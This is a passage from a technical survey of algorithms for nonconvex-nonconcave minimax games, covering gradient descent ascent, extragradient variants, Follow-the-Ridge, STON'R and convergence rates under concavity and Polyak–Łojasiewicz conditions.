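The stability condition B < A/γ fails at every ratio γ, because A = −2 and B = 0. The condition requires the Jacobian J_γ to have a negative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries, B − A/γ), but here the trace is 2/γ, which shrinks as γ grows but stays positive. The trace is the rate at which the flow expands small areas, and a flow that expands areas cannot draw all nearby points into the origin.

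Zhang and colleagues prove that two common modifications of GDA, momentum and alternation, do not help either. Momentum adds a multiple of the previous step to each new one. For any amount of momentum in the standard "heavy ball" form, GDA converges only if the eigenvalues of ηJ_γ lie inside an ellipse to the left of the imaginary axis. With alternation, the max-player computes its slope after the min-player has moved. In this game, the min-player's step multiplies areas by 1 + 2η/γ and the max-player's step leaves them unchanged, so each round expands areas.

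### Extragradient and optimistic gradient descent

Extragradient, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, computes two gradients per step. Both players first take an ordinary GDA step to a trial point. They then return to where they were and take the real step using the gradient at the trial point, so each player responds to where the opponent is heading. Optimistic gradient descent has a similar effect but computes only one new gradient per step. It steps using twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

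Let λ be an eigenvalue of ηJ_γ. Near a stationary point, GDA multiplies the corresponding component of the displacement by 1 + λ, while extragradient multiplies it by

1 + λ + λ².

In the bilinear game xy, the eigenvalues are imaginary, so λ = iω and λ² = −ω². Each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 + ω² for GDA and by 1 − ω² + ω⁴ for extragradient. The extragradient factor is below 1 when ω is between 0 and 1, so extragradient converges where GDA spirals outwards. Zhang and colleagues show that extragradient with small enough steps converges near every local saddle point with an invertible Jacobian, even when both players use the same step size.

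Local minimax points can require more. For −x² + xy, Zhang and colleagues find that both methods fail if the steps are equal or if the max-player's step η is too small, but that other choices work. Putting the eigenvalues into the formula for extragradient gives the exact conditions:

η > 2 and γ > η(η² + 2η + 4)/(η − 2).

The ratio must therefore be at least about 54. With η = 4 and γ = 100, GDA increases the distance from the origin by about 11% per step in the long run, while extragradient reduces it by about 2%. Optimistic gradient descent also needs η > 2 and a sufficiently large ratio.

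An analysis based on the small-step flow does not capture this effect. Since λ is proportional to η, the λ² term becomes negligible as η goes to zero, and all three methods follow the same flow. Increasing the ratio γ does not have the same effect as increasing η. For large γ, each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by about 1 + (2η − η²)/γ, so γ affects only the speed.

The trial step and the real step can differ in length. Zhang and colleagues prove that shortening the real step relative to the trial step never makes a stable point unstable. In −x² + xy, if the real step is very short and γ is large, the trial step for y only has to exceed about 1. *Explore aggressively, update conservatively* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) also recommends longer trial steps, but because of noise. It shows that ordinary extragradient with noisy gradients can fail to converge even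 in bilinear games.

Large steps for y cause trouble elsewhere, though. Give the max-player a second variable with ordinary downward curvature:

−x² + xy₁ − y₂².

The origin is still a local minimax point. Extragradient needs η > 2 to converge in x and y₁, but in y₂, where λ = −2η, it converges only if η < 1/2. No choice of η and γ works if the max-player uses the same step size for y₁ and y₂.

### Two-timescale extragradient

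Chae and colleagues therefore keep η below 1/L, where L bounds the size of the Jacobian with equal speeds at every point, and ask where extragradient converges when γ is large. They call this method two-timescale extragradient. Their analysis replaces the usual flow with one that retains the effect of the trial step. If v_γ(z) is the direction in which GDA moves at z = (x, y), the modified flow is

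dz/dt = (I − (η/2)J_γ(z))⁻¹ v_γ(z).

An eigenvalue λ of J_γ becomes λ/(1 − ηλ/2), whose real part is negative exactly when

Re λ < (η/2)|λ|².

So a point can be stable even if λ has a positive real part, as long as λ's imaginary part is large enough. For −x² + xy with γ > 1, Re λ and |λ|² both equal 1/γ, so the condition for stability is again η > 2.

When γ is large, the eigenvalues at a non-degenerate point fall into a fast group related to B and a slow group related to the Schur complement. Chae and colleagues find a third group at degenerate points, where the leader interacts with the follower's flat directions. These eigenvalues come in pairs close to ±iσ/√γ, where σ measures the interaction's strength. Their real parts are much smaller and can have either sign. Let s₀ be the largest value that Re λ/|λ|² approaches within this group as γ grows.

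The main theorem assumes that f is twice continuously differentiable, that the Jacobian is invertible at the point, and that B or the restricted Schur complement S_res is invertible too. The following statements are then equivalent:

- B ⪯ 0, S_res ⪰ 0 and s₀ < 1/(2L).
- For every η in some range just below 1/L, the point attracts two-timescale extragradient at all sufficiently large ratios.

The first two inequalities hold at every calm local minimax point, but the third is an extra restriction. For example, s₀ = 1/c² at the origin of −x² + cxy, so extragradient requires η > 2/c² when γ is large.

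| Payoff | η must be above | η must be below (1/L) |
|---|---|---|
| −x² + xy | 2 | 0.41 |
| −x² + 2xy | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| −x² + 5xy | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The origin is a local minimax point in all three games, but the theorem guarantees convergence only in the third, where the interaction is strong compared with the min-player's negative curvature.

Chae and colleagues also prove that if η is below about 0.62/L and γ is large enough, the starting points from which the method converges to a strict non-minimax point have total volume zero. A strict non-minimax point is one where B has a positive eigenvalue or S_res has a negative one. The result requires B or S_res to be invertible, but it doesn't require the Jacobian to be invertible.

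Two-timescale extragradient can therefore miss local minimax points where s₀ is too large, as in −x² + xy, and local minimax points that count as strict non-minimax, such as the origin of −x² + xy³.

These results are local, but Chae and colleagues extend them under the Minty condition, which requires a point (x*, y*) such that

(x − x*)ᵀ ∂f/∂x − (y − y*)ᵀ ∂f/∂y ≥ 0 for every x and y.

This means the direction of equal-step GDA never points away from (x*, y*). With suitable step sizes, every limit point of the iterates is then stationary. If the iterates also converge, and every stationary point that is not local minimax is strict non-minimax, the method reaches a local minimax point from almost every starting point.

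The Minty condition is very restrictive because it forces (x*, y*) to be a global saddle point. Setting y = y* shows that f(x, y*) never falls as x moves away from x*, and setting x = x* shows that f(x*, y) never rises as y moves away from y*. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) also notes this. The global result therefore excludes every game whose minimax and maximin values differ, and the order of play matters most in those games.

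### An open problem

In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent almost never ends at a strict saddle point, so if it converges, it typically finds a local minimum. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, ask whether games have a comparable method that uses gradients but not second derivatives. They doubt that Jin and colleagues' definition of local optimality is the right one, so they invite either a new method or a new definition.

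One proposed alternative is the local restricted minimax point, where the follower may reply only in directions in which B is not flat. The second-order condition then becomes A − CB†Cᵀ ⪰ 0 in every direction, not only those that the restricted Schur complement tests. This definition suits extragradient well because, if B ⪯ 0 and the invertibility assumptions hold, a point that meets the condition is stable under the modified flow for any trial step that the theory allows, once γ is large.

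The new definition excludes the origin of −x² + xy because B = 0 and the follower is not allowed to reply. Chae and colleagues find the original definition questionable because the origin may not be a global minimax point. But their argument restricts y to between −1 and 1 while allowing x to be large. On the whole plane, the origin is a global minimax point. With constraints, a local solution often fails to be global even in ordinary minimisation.

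This point is also worth keeping because, as in the earlier example of xy, it becomes a strict local minimax point if the follower incurs a small penalty for moving. It satisfies the alternative definition for every small enough positive penalty, but not when the penalty is zero.

Kim and Kim (2024), in *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points*, change the method instead. The min-player still moves with step size η/γ, but the max-player computes its slope as if the min-player had moved with the larger step size η/√γ. At γ = 100, this preview is ten times as long as the min-player's own step. In −x² + xy, the max-player then moves along

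x − (η/√γ)(y − 2x).

The term −(η/√γ)y acts like a penalty on y but does not move the stationary points. The trace is now 2/γ − η/√γ, which is negative when γ > 4/η². For η = 0.4, this holds for any ratio γ above 25. Ordinary alternation uses a preview of size η/γ, which changes the trace only to (2 − η)/γ, so the trace is still positive for small steps.

Kim and Kim apply this change to both parts of each extragradient step. Under the same invertibility assumptions, they prove that a point attracts the method at all sufficiently large ratios if and only if B ⪯ 0 and S_res ⪰ 0. This holds for every η below 1/L, without the restriction on s₀. If η is somewhat smaller, the method also almost never ends at a strict non-minimax point. In a test on −x² + 2xy, it converged to the origin at γ = 20 but not at γ = 2. GDA, two-timescale extragradient and the ordinary alternating version failed at both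 ratios.

This method comes closest to reaching all the local minimax points that gradient descent ascent misses, but it still avoids some that are not calm. The required ratio is also unknown in advance. A second version increases γ slightly more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, so no ratio has to be chosen. Kim and Kim prove that this version converges locally, but they do not prove that it avoids strict non-minimax points. Their global results for both versions assume a property that implies the Minty condition, and hence that a global saddle point exists.

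### Follow-the-Ridge

If a method may use second derivatives, it can correct the max-player's step directly. Follow-the-Ridge, by Wang, Zhang and Ba, is based on the ridge, the set of points where the max-player's slope is zero. When the min-player moves by Δx, the max-player's nearby best reply moves by about −B⁻¹CᵀΔx. The method adds this movement to the max-player's ordinary step:

x ← x − η_x ∂f/∂x,

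y ← y + η_y ∂f/∂y + η_x B⁻¹Cᵀ ∂f/∂x.

To see the effect, let u be the min-player's displacement from a stationary point, and let w be the max-player's distance from its best reply to u. Near the stationary point, the updates become

w ← (I + η_y B)w and u ← (I − η_x S)u − η_x Cw,

where S is the Schur complement. The max-player's error now shrinks or grows on its own, whatever the min-player does. For small steps, the point is stable if B ≺ 0 and S ≻ 0, which are the conditions for a strict local minimax point, and unstable if either matrix has an eigenvalue of the wrong sign. This is true for any ratio of step sizes, and since the relevant eigenvalues are real, the players don't circle the point.

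The correction requires solving a linear system in B at each step, and it is undefined where B is singular. Follow-the-Ridge therefore cannot be applied to −x² + xy. The guarantee is also only local, so it may not hold when the method starts far away.

### Methods guaranteed to find a stationary point

Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, introduced a method, STON'R, that converges from a start that is easy to find. The players choose points in a box, and STON'R always starts at the same corner. It calls a coordinate satisfied if its slope is zero, or if the coordinate is at the edge of its range and the slope pushes it outwards. STON'R tries to satisfy the coordinates one at a time:

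1. It moves the first coordinate until that coordinate is satisfied.
2. It then moves the next one, while adjusting the earlier coordinates to keep them satisfied. Second derivatives determine the direction.
3. If the path hits the edge of the box and cannot continue, STON'R may return to an earlier coordinate and look for another point that satisfies it.

The convergence proof relies on a counting argument, because no quantity improves steadily along the path. The path consists of stages, which can begin at only finitely many points. Each of these points has at most one successor and at most one predecessor, and the starting corner has no predecessor. The path therefore never returns to an earlier point, because that point would need an extra predecessor. Since the points are finite in number, the path must stop, and it can stop only where every coordinate is satisfied.

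The solution that STON'R guarantees is therefore a first-order Nash equilibrium. The paper calls it a "local min-max equilibrium", but it need not be a local saddle point or a local minimax point. Take the earlier game

(3/2)x² + 2xy + (1/2)y²,

with x and y both between −1 and 1, and start from (−1, −1). STON'R first increases x to 2/3, where the min-player's slope is zero. It then increases y while keeping x = −2y/3, and stops at the origin. The max-player is at a local minimum there, but no other point in the square satisfies both coordinates.

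Daskalakis and colleagues compared STON'R with three other methods in two games on the same square. Near the origin, the first game's payoff is approximately −5x² + 6xy − y², so the origin is a strict local minimax point that GDA can reach only if its ascent step size is more than 5 times its descent step size. In their plots, GDA and extragradient cycled from every start except the origin, while Follow-the-Ridge converged. In the second game, these three methods converged to the origin only from nearby starts. From further away, Follow-the-Ridge ended at corners that were not equilibria. STON'R reached the origin in both games from (−1, −1).

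First-order methods can also have global guarantees if the game has enough structure. *A first-order method for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz condition* (2025) assumes that, among nearly optimal replies, the max-player's slope can be zero only at a global best reply. The method can then minimise the global envelope φ with approximate gradients. But as Dong and colleagues point out, it has to start from a nearly optimal reply, which may be hard to find.

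Dong and colleagues avoid that requirement by turning the game into a minimisation problem. They measure how much the max-player could still gain by moving, subject to a penalty for distance:

G(x, y) = max over v of [ f(x, v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖² ] − f(x, y).

If p is large enough, the maximisation is strongly concave and therefore easy. G is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the max-player's slope is zero. The method then runs gradient descent in both x and y on

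f(x, y) + ρG(x, y).

Dong and colleagues prove that, for a large enough fixed ρ, this method finds a point where both players' slopes are at most ε, using on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This is about as fast as gradient descent in ordinary minimisation. The proof assumes that the iterates stay in a bounded region and that a regularity condition holds. The condition holds if B is invertible wherever the max-player's slope is zero in that region.

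The condition does not restrict the sign of B, so the method can converge to a point where y is a poor choice for the max-player. For f(x, y) = x² + y² − y⁴/4, the max-player's best replies are y = ±√2, but f and G both have a local minimum at the origin. Gradient descent on their weighted sum therefore converges to the origin from nearby starting points, whereas GDA would move y away from zero. The method is thus an advance in finding stationary points, but it does not solve the open problem.

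### Cycles and spurious limits

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher showed in 2021 that many min-max algorithms can converge to spurious sets that contain no stationary point. According to Daskalakis and colleagues, the affected methods include those that use gradients, second derivatives or payoffs alone, and the failures occur even in simple games.

The strength of the interaction between the players often decides what happens. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, studied a method that extragradient approximates. At each step, the proximal point method solves a small game in which both players incur a penalty for moving away from their current positions. One of their examples is

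(x + 3)(x + 1)(x − 1)(x − 3) + cxy − (y + 3)(y + 1)(y − 1)(y − 3).

At c = 1, the method converges to one of four stationary points, depending on where it starts. At c = 10 it goes into a cycle, and at c = 100 it converges to the same stationary point from every plotted start. Extragradient goes through similar stages.

At c = 100, the method converges to the origin, the only stationary point, even though each player could gain by moving in either direction while the other stays put (A = −20 and B = 20). The origin is therefore neither local minimax nor local maximin. It attracts the method only because the strong interaction between the players turns them back whenever they start to leave.

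In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2022) find the same trade-off for extragradient with equal steps. A stronger interaction makes stationary points more attractive to extragradient, including points that are not local minimax, and less attractive to GDA. They also trained a very simple GAN on CIFAR-10, with a one-layer discriminator and a generator that only shifts random noise. From the same starting point, GDA diverged, alternating GDA cycled and extragradient converged. With a quadratic penalty on both players' parameters, GDA cycled instead of diverging, and the cycle shrank to a point as the penalty increased.

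A method can cycle because the game has no local minimax point, rather than because the method is flawed. At c = 10, the origin is still the only stationary point of the polynomial game, and B is positive there, so the game has no local minimax point. Even a method that converged only to local minimax points would have to cycle or diverge.

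## What becomes easier when the maximising player's problem is concave?

If the payoff is strongly concave in y, meaning that B ⪯ −μI everywhere for some μ > 0, then it has a single peak in y for each x. This rules out two problems that are common in the games above, where the max-player may settle on a poor reply or its best reply may jump from one peak to another as x changes. The results below also need the max-player's set Y to be convex and the same for every x. Games in which one player's choice restricts the other's are much harder, as the next section explains.

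### One reply to each choice

Under strong concavity, the best reply y(x) moves at most κ times as far as x does, where κ = L/μ and, as before, L bounds how fast the slopes of f change. To see this when y is unconstrained, suppose that the min-player moves from x₁ to x₂. The max-player's slope at y(x₁) was zero, so it is now at most L‖x₂ − x₁‖. Strong concavity makes the slope at a distance d from the peak at least μd, so the new peak is at most κ‖x₂ − x₁‖ away from the old one. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) uses the same bound for constrained replies.

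Because of this bound, the local envelope φ_ε equals the global envelope φ near x* whenever y* is a local maximiser of f(x*, y). Such a y* is the only best reply to x*, so y* = y(x*). For every x within ε/κ of x*, the best reply y(x) lies within ε of y*, so φ_ε(x) = φ(x). The local minimax points are therefore exactly the local minima of φ, each paired with its best reply. If X is compact, φ has a minimum, so a local minimax point exists.

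The derivation of the Schur complement gave the slope of f(x, y(x)) for replies where the max-player's slope is zero. The same formula holds for φ even if the reply lies on the boundary of Y, where that slope need not be zero. Let the min-player move from x to x + u. Keeping the old reply cannot beat the best reply to x + u, and the new reply cannot beat the best reply to x. This gives

f(x + u, y(x)) − f(x, y(x)) ≤ φ(x + u) − φ(x) ≤ f(x + u, y(x + u)) − f(x, y(x + u)).

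In each outer difference only x changes, so for small u both are roughly the slope ∂f/∂x times u. The two slopes belong to the replies y(x) and y(x + u), which merge as u shrinks. Hence

∇φ(x) = ∂f/∂x at (x, y(x)).

An algorithm that knows the best reply can therefore find the slope of φ without working out how the reply changes with x.

### Local saddle points can still be missing

Concavity in y does nothing for the min-player's half of the saddle test. Take

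f(x, y) = −x²/2 + xy, with x and y both between −1 and 1.

The payoff is linear in y, so the best reply to a positive x is 1 and the best reply to a negative x is −1. The envelope φ(x) = |x| − x²/2 is smallest at x = 0, so the origin is a global minimax point. Near (0, 0), the local envelope ε|x| − x²/2 is non-negative for |x| ≤ 2ε, so the origin is also a local minimax point.

The game has no local saddle point. For any fixed y the payoff is concave in x, so a local minimum in x can only be at x = 1 or x = −1. If x = 1, the payoff is y − 1/2, and the max-player chooses y = 1. But when y = 1 the payoff is x − x²/2, which rises until x = 1, so the min-player can lower it by decreasing x. The same argument, with the signs reversed, rules out x = −1.

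Even strong concavity does not guarantee that a saddle point exists. If we subtract y²/4 from the payoff, then μ = 1/2 and φ(x) = x²/2 near zero, so the origin is now a strict local minimax point. The same argument as before shows that there is still no saddle point.

### Kinks and the Moreau envelope

When f is concave in y but not strongly concave, several replies can tie. Every local minimax point still has x* at a local minimum of φ, because φ is never below φ_ε and the two are equal at x*. The converse fails. In the bilinear game xy, the problem was only that some best replies to x = 0 were the wrong partners, but there may be no right partner at all. Consider

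f(x, y) = x³y − |x|³/2, with x and y both between −1 and 1.

Here φ(x) = |x|³/2, which has its minimum at x = 0, where every reply gives the same value. The max-player can deter small moves to the right only with replies of at least 1/2, so y* must be at least 1/2. Deterring small moves to the left requires y* to be at most −1/2, so no y* works at x = 0. No other x works either, because φ decreases as x approaches 0 from either side. The game therefore has no local minimax point, even though it is twice continuously differentiable, linear in y and played on a compact set.

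Ties also produce kinks in φ, such as the one in |x| − x²/2. These kinks can be like that of |x| but not like that of −|x|, because φ is weakly convex, meaning that φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex. To see this, note that uᵀAu is never below −L‖u‖², so adding (L/2)‖x‖² to the payoff makes it convex in x for every y, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Jin and colleagues state this property without assuming that f is concave in y. Concavity helps because it lets an algorithm compute φ.

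Even a mild kink makes the slope a poor measure of progress. The slope of |x| has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so it is no smaller at 0.0001 than at 100. The usual remedy is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of φ:

M(x) = min over w of [ φ(w) + L‖w − x‖² ].

The penalty curves upwards by 2L, more than φ can curve downwards, so a single point w(x) minimises the sum of φ and the penalty. M is differentiable, and its gradient at x is 2L(x − w(x)). This gradient is also a subgradient of φ at w(x). In one dimension, a subgradient at a kink is a slope between the two one-sided slopes. If the gradient of M at x has size at most ε, then w(x) is within ε/(2L) of x, and φ has a subgradient of size at most ε there.

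In the box game, L = 1 is large enough for weak convexity, and M(x) = x² for |x| ≤ 1/2. At x = 0.01, the slope of φ is 0.99 and the slope of M is 0.02.

### Stationary for φ or stationary for f

Researchers measure success in these games in two ways. A choice x is ε-stationary for φ if the slope of φ, or of M when φ has kinks, is at most ε. A pair (x, y) is ε-stationary for f if both players' slopes are at most ε, with an adjustment at the boundary of Y. Under strong concavity the two notions agree when ε = 0, but not when there is some error. In the game

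xy − (μ/2)y²,

φ(x) = x²/(2μ). If μ = 0.01, the pair (0.001, 0) has slopes of 0 and 0.001, so it looks almost stationary. But the best reply to x = 0.001 is y = 0.1, and the slope of φ there is 0.1, larger by a factor of 100.

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, work out how accuracy for f translates into accuracy for φ. Under strong concavity, a slope of 2ε for φ requires a pair that is stationary for f to within ε/(2κ). If f is merely concave in y, accuracy of order ε for φ requires accuracy of order ε² for f. A method that needs 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations for f then needs 1/ε⁷ for φ, so it is easy to misread comparisons between papers that use different measures. Getting from an x that is nearly stationary for φ to a pair that is nearly stationary for f only requires some extra ascent steps in y.

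The right measure depends on what the user wants. In adversarial training, the user usually wants a robust classifier x rather than the attack y, and this favours φ.

### How fast gradient descent ascent gets there

The direct way to minimise φ is to repeatedly solve the max-player's problem almost exactly and then move x one step downhill. Jin and colleagues show that after T such steps, the average squared slope of M is at most a constant multiple of 1/√T, plus 4L times the maximisation error. Reaching a slope of ε therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ steps in x, each with its own inner maximisation.

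GDA takes a single ascent step instead, so y may be far from the best reply. Lin and colleagues proved in a 2019 paper that GDA still works if the min-player moves slowly enough. Under strong concavity, each ascent step reduces the distance to the best reply by a constant factor, while each step in x shifts the best reply by at most κ times the step's length. With small steps in x, the total lag stays small compared with the total decrease in φ. Since φ cannot decrease forever, its slope must eventually become small.

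That argument fails for merely concave payoffs, because the best reply can jump even when x barely moves. But the value φ(x) cannot jump if f changes at a bounded rate in x, so the proof tracks the payoff gap φ(x) − f(x, y) instead of the distance from y to the best reply. It divides the run into blocks of steps and measures progress within each block against the best reply at the start of that block.

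The 2024 paper simplifies these proofs and also covers payoffs with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks. The table gives the order of the number of gradient evaluations that suffice to find an ε-stationary point of φ. "Noisy" means the algorithm uses only random estimates of the gradient, as in training on samples of data.

| Payoff | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| smooth, strongly concave in y | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |
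| smooth, concave in y | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |
| with kinks, strongly concave in y | 1/ε⁶, up to logarithms | 1/ε⁶, up to logarithms |
| with kinks, concave in y | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁸ |

With exact gradients and a smooth payoff, the step-size ratio γ is of order κ² in the strongly concave case and 1/ε⁴ in the concave one. Halving ε multiplies the complexity bound by 4 in the strongly concave case and by 64 in the concave one.

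The guarantee is weaker than ordinary convergence. GDA visits an ε-stationary point at some step, not necessarily the last, and the algorithm returns an x picked at random from its path. The guarantee also doesn't require y to settle, so it doesn't contradict GDA's failure to converge in the game xy. If y must stay between −1 and 1 in that game, x can stay near zero while y keeps swinging between the two ends. For convex-concave games, Lin and colleagues suggest running GDA twice, once with a fast max-player and once with a fast min-player. The x from the first run and the y from the second form an approximate saddle point.

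Other methods have better bounds than GDA. For smooth, strongly concave games, no gradient method can improve on √κ/ε² in general, and several methods with nested loops match this up to logarithmic factors. For games that are concave but not strongly concave, the best known bound is about 1/ε³, and according to the 2024 paper, no lower bound is known. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this bound is a million evaluations, compared with a trillion for GDA. These are worst-case figures, and GDA is much simpler to run.

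The 2019 paper also includes an adversarial training experiment in which the attacker's objective includes a penalty proportional to the squared size of its change to each image. A large enough penalty makes the attacker's problem strongly concave. Lin and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, comparing GDA at a ratio of 20 with a method that took 20 ascent steps for every descent step. GDA reached higher test accuracy in the same time on all three datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The result is some evidence that solving the inner problem more fully wastes computation, but it does not test the theorem, because the ratio of 20 did not come from an estimate of κ.

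### Escaping maxima of φ

A point where φ is flat may be a local maximum of φ, or a saddle point in the calculus sense. For example, −x² − y² gives φ(x) = −x², and GDA stays at the origin if it starts there. Second derivatives can rule out such points. In *A Homogeneous Second-Order Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Strongly Concave Minimax Problems*, Chen, Xu and Zhang (2026) aim for points where the slope of φ is at most of order ε and its curvature is at least about −√ε in every direction. In their unconstrained setting, the curvature of φ is the Schur complement S at the best reply, so these conditions approximate the necessary conditions for a local minimax point.

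Each iteration has three parts:

1. Accelerated gradient ascent brings y close to the best reply.
2. The algorithm computes the slope g = ∂f/∂x and the Schur complement S there. It then finds the eigenvector (u, v) for the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with S and g in its top row and gᵀ and −α in its bottom row, where α is a small positive constant and v is a single number.
3. It moves x a fixed distance along u/v, or along u itself if v is close to zero, choosing the sign that does not go uphill.

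The eigenvector combines two kinds of step. If −δ is the smallest eigenvalue, then u/v = −(S + δI)⁻¹g, which is a Newton step with extra damping. If g is zero and S has an eigenvalue below −α, then v is zero and u points in the direction of most negative curvature. The algorithm therefore moves away from a maximum of φ, where a gradient step would be zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that about 1/ε^1.5 iterations are enough, up to logarithms. Earlier second-order methods already had this rate, but the new method solves a simpler subproblem. An inexact version never forms the full matrix and needs about 1/ε^1.75 products of second derivatives with a vector. Every iteration contains its own ascent loop and eigenvector computation, so these counts are not directly comparable with the 1/ε² of GDA.

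### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in place of concavity

Neural networks rarely make the max-player's problem concave. The one-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition asks for less:

‖∂f/∂y‖² ≥ 2μ(φ(x) − f(x, y)) for every x and y.

If φ(x) − f(x, y) ≤ ‖∂f/∂y‖²/(2μ), where φ(x) is the maximum of f(x, y′) over y′, then a reply y with a small slope is nearly optimal, and a reply with zero slope is a global best reply. Strong concavity in y implies this condition because it bounds f(x, y′) above by a downward parabola in y′ whose highest value is f(x, y) + ‖∂f/∂y‖²/(2μ).

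The converse is false. By Mourrat's criterion for smooth, non-constant functions of one variable on a bounded interval, the condition holds for the max-player exactly when the payoff curves downwards wherever its slope is zero. The payoff −y²/(1 + y²) on the interval from −2 to 2 satisfies the condition, although it curves upwards once |y| exceeds about 0.58.

Best replies need not be unique under the PŁ condition. If the payoff is −y₁² and the max-player also controls y₂, every value of y₂ is equally good. But when y is unconstrained, the condition guarantees that some best reply lies within ‖∂f/∂y‖/μ of the current y. If y* is a best reply to x*, some best reply to x therefore lies within κ‖x − x*‖ of y*, and the earlier argument still applies. The local minimax points are again the local minima of φ, now paired with any best reply, which concavity alone does not guarantee.

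Concavity also removes the points where GDA settles even though y is not a local maximum. When x and y are single numbers and B is negative, the stability condition C² > AB is equivalent to S > 0, so every stable point is strict local minimax, whatever the ratio. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues extend this to higher dimensions in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* (2021). They prove that GDA with a suitable ratio converges to strict local minimax points from almost every start. Unlike the results that rest on the Minty condition, theirs does not require a global saddle point, so it covers functions such as −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y², which has none.

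The result can hold only if B and S are invertible at the stationary points. In x⁴ − y², GDA with small steps converges to the origin, which is local minimax but not strict because S = 0. Fiez and colleagues state that B is always invertible at stationary points of these games, but the PŁ condition alone does not ensure this. For example, −y₁² satisfies the condition, but B is not invertible if y has a second coordinate. Their rate of about 1/ε² steps is for reaching a pair with small slopes, and they give no rate for reaching a local minimax point.

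In 2026, Ha, whose requirement of a ratio of order κ² appeared earlier, proved that under the PŁ condition GDA with a fixed ratio and non-increasing steps needs on the order of κ²/ε² gradient evaluations in the worst case. Gradient noise adds a term of order κ⁴/ε⁴. Tuning the ratio cannot improve on this, and raising it further only makes the min-player's steps too short to cross a long, gentle slope. Smoothed-AGDA, a variant that alternates the players' steps and keeps x close to a running average of its past values, needs only about κ/ε² evaluations with exact gradients. Ha reports that Pan and Li proved no first-order method can do better under the PŁ condition. Strong concavity lowers the figure to √κ/ε², a factor of 10 fewer evaluations when κ = 100.

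The condition is also demanding because it must hold for every reply. *A first-order method for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka-Lojasiewicz condition* gives an example with x between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 1. Writing t = 1 − y², the payoff is

−t² + xt³ + (x − 1)²/2 − x.

The best reply is y = 0, but the slope is also zero at y = 1, where the payoff is lower by x − 1. This violates the PŁ condition. The paper's weaker condition covers only replies that fall short of the best by at most (x − 1)/2, which leaves out y = 1. The region it covers shrinks to nothing as the algorithm approaches the solution at x = 1, where φ is smallest. The paper's bound for this game is still about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithms.

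### When the minimising player has the structure instead

Now suppose that f is convex in x but not concave in y. Local minimax points and local saddle points are then the same. At a local minimax point, the min-player cannot lower the payoff to first order by moving in any allowed direction. Because f is convex in x, x* is therefore a global minimum of f(x, y*) over x, whereas a local saddle point requires only a local minimum.

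But both kinds of point may be missing. The game −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy is linear in x, and the earlier search found no local minimax point in it. Its envelope φ is convex, as a maximum of functions that are convex in x, so minimising φ would be easy if one could evaluate it. But evaluating φ requires a global maximum over y, which is NP-hard to find in general. Concavity in y would make φ easy to evaluate, but it does not make φ convex.

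Convexity or concavity helps most when it is in the follower's variable, so convexity in x is more useful if the max-player leads. If f is strongly convex in x, the min-player has a single best reply to each y, and the local maximin points are exactly the local maxima of ψ(y) = min over x of f(x, y).

Without assuming that f is concave in y, *A Unified Single-loop Alternating Gradient Projection Algorithm* (2020) gives a bound of order 1/ε² if f is strongly convex in x and 1/ε⁴ if it is only convex. These bounds are for stationarity of f, which does not distinguish local minimax points from local maximin points. For example, the origin is a stationary point of (3/2)x² + 2xy + (1/2)y², but it is local maximin and not local minimax.

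## How hard is it to find any of these points in the worst case?

Without concavity or a similar condition, finding even a stationary point of a smooth game can take exponentially many evaluations of the payoff and its gradient. Most of the results behind this statement date from 2026. They concern a weaker target than a local saddle point or a local minimax point, although the papers often give it a similar name.

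### What complexity papers call a local min-max point

In the 2020 paper that gave the example (x − y)², Daskalakis and colleagues call a pair an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if neither player can gain ε or more by moving at most δ while the opponent stays put. They focus on values of δ below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the slopes of f change. Curvature can then change the payoff by at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε, so every stationary point qualifies, even though the definition resembles that of an approximate local saddle point.

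For example, both players have made their worst nearby choice at the origin of y² − x². Here L = 2, so for ε = 0.01 the definition covers only moves shorter than 0.1. No such move gains either player 0.01, so the origin qualifies.

If we allow larger moves, there may be no solution. For example, for the function (x − y)² on the unit square with ε = 0.01, every pair with x = y is a solution when δ = 0.07, but there is no solution when δ = 0.3.

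Daskalakis and colleagues show that, for small δ, the problem is equivalent to finding an approximate fixed point of projected GDA, which returns players to the nearest allowed point after each step. The fixed points of projected GDA are the first-order Nash equilibria of an earlier section, and we call them stationary points here. They exist even if one player's choice restricts the other's, as long as the set of allowed pairs is convex and compact. If each player has its own convex set, every local saddle point and every local minimax point of a smooth game is stationary, but a stationary point need not be either.

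### PPAD and query complexity

There are two ways to measure how hard such a point is to find. One is to give the algorithm a formula or program for f and ask how long it must run. The other is to give the algorithm only the values of f and its gradient at points it queries, and count the queries it needs.

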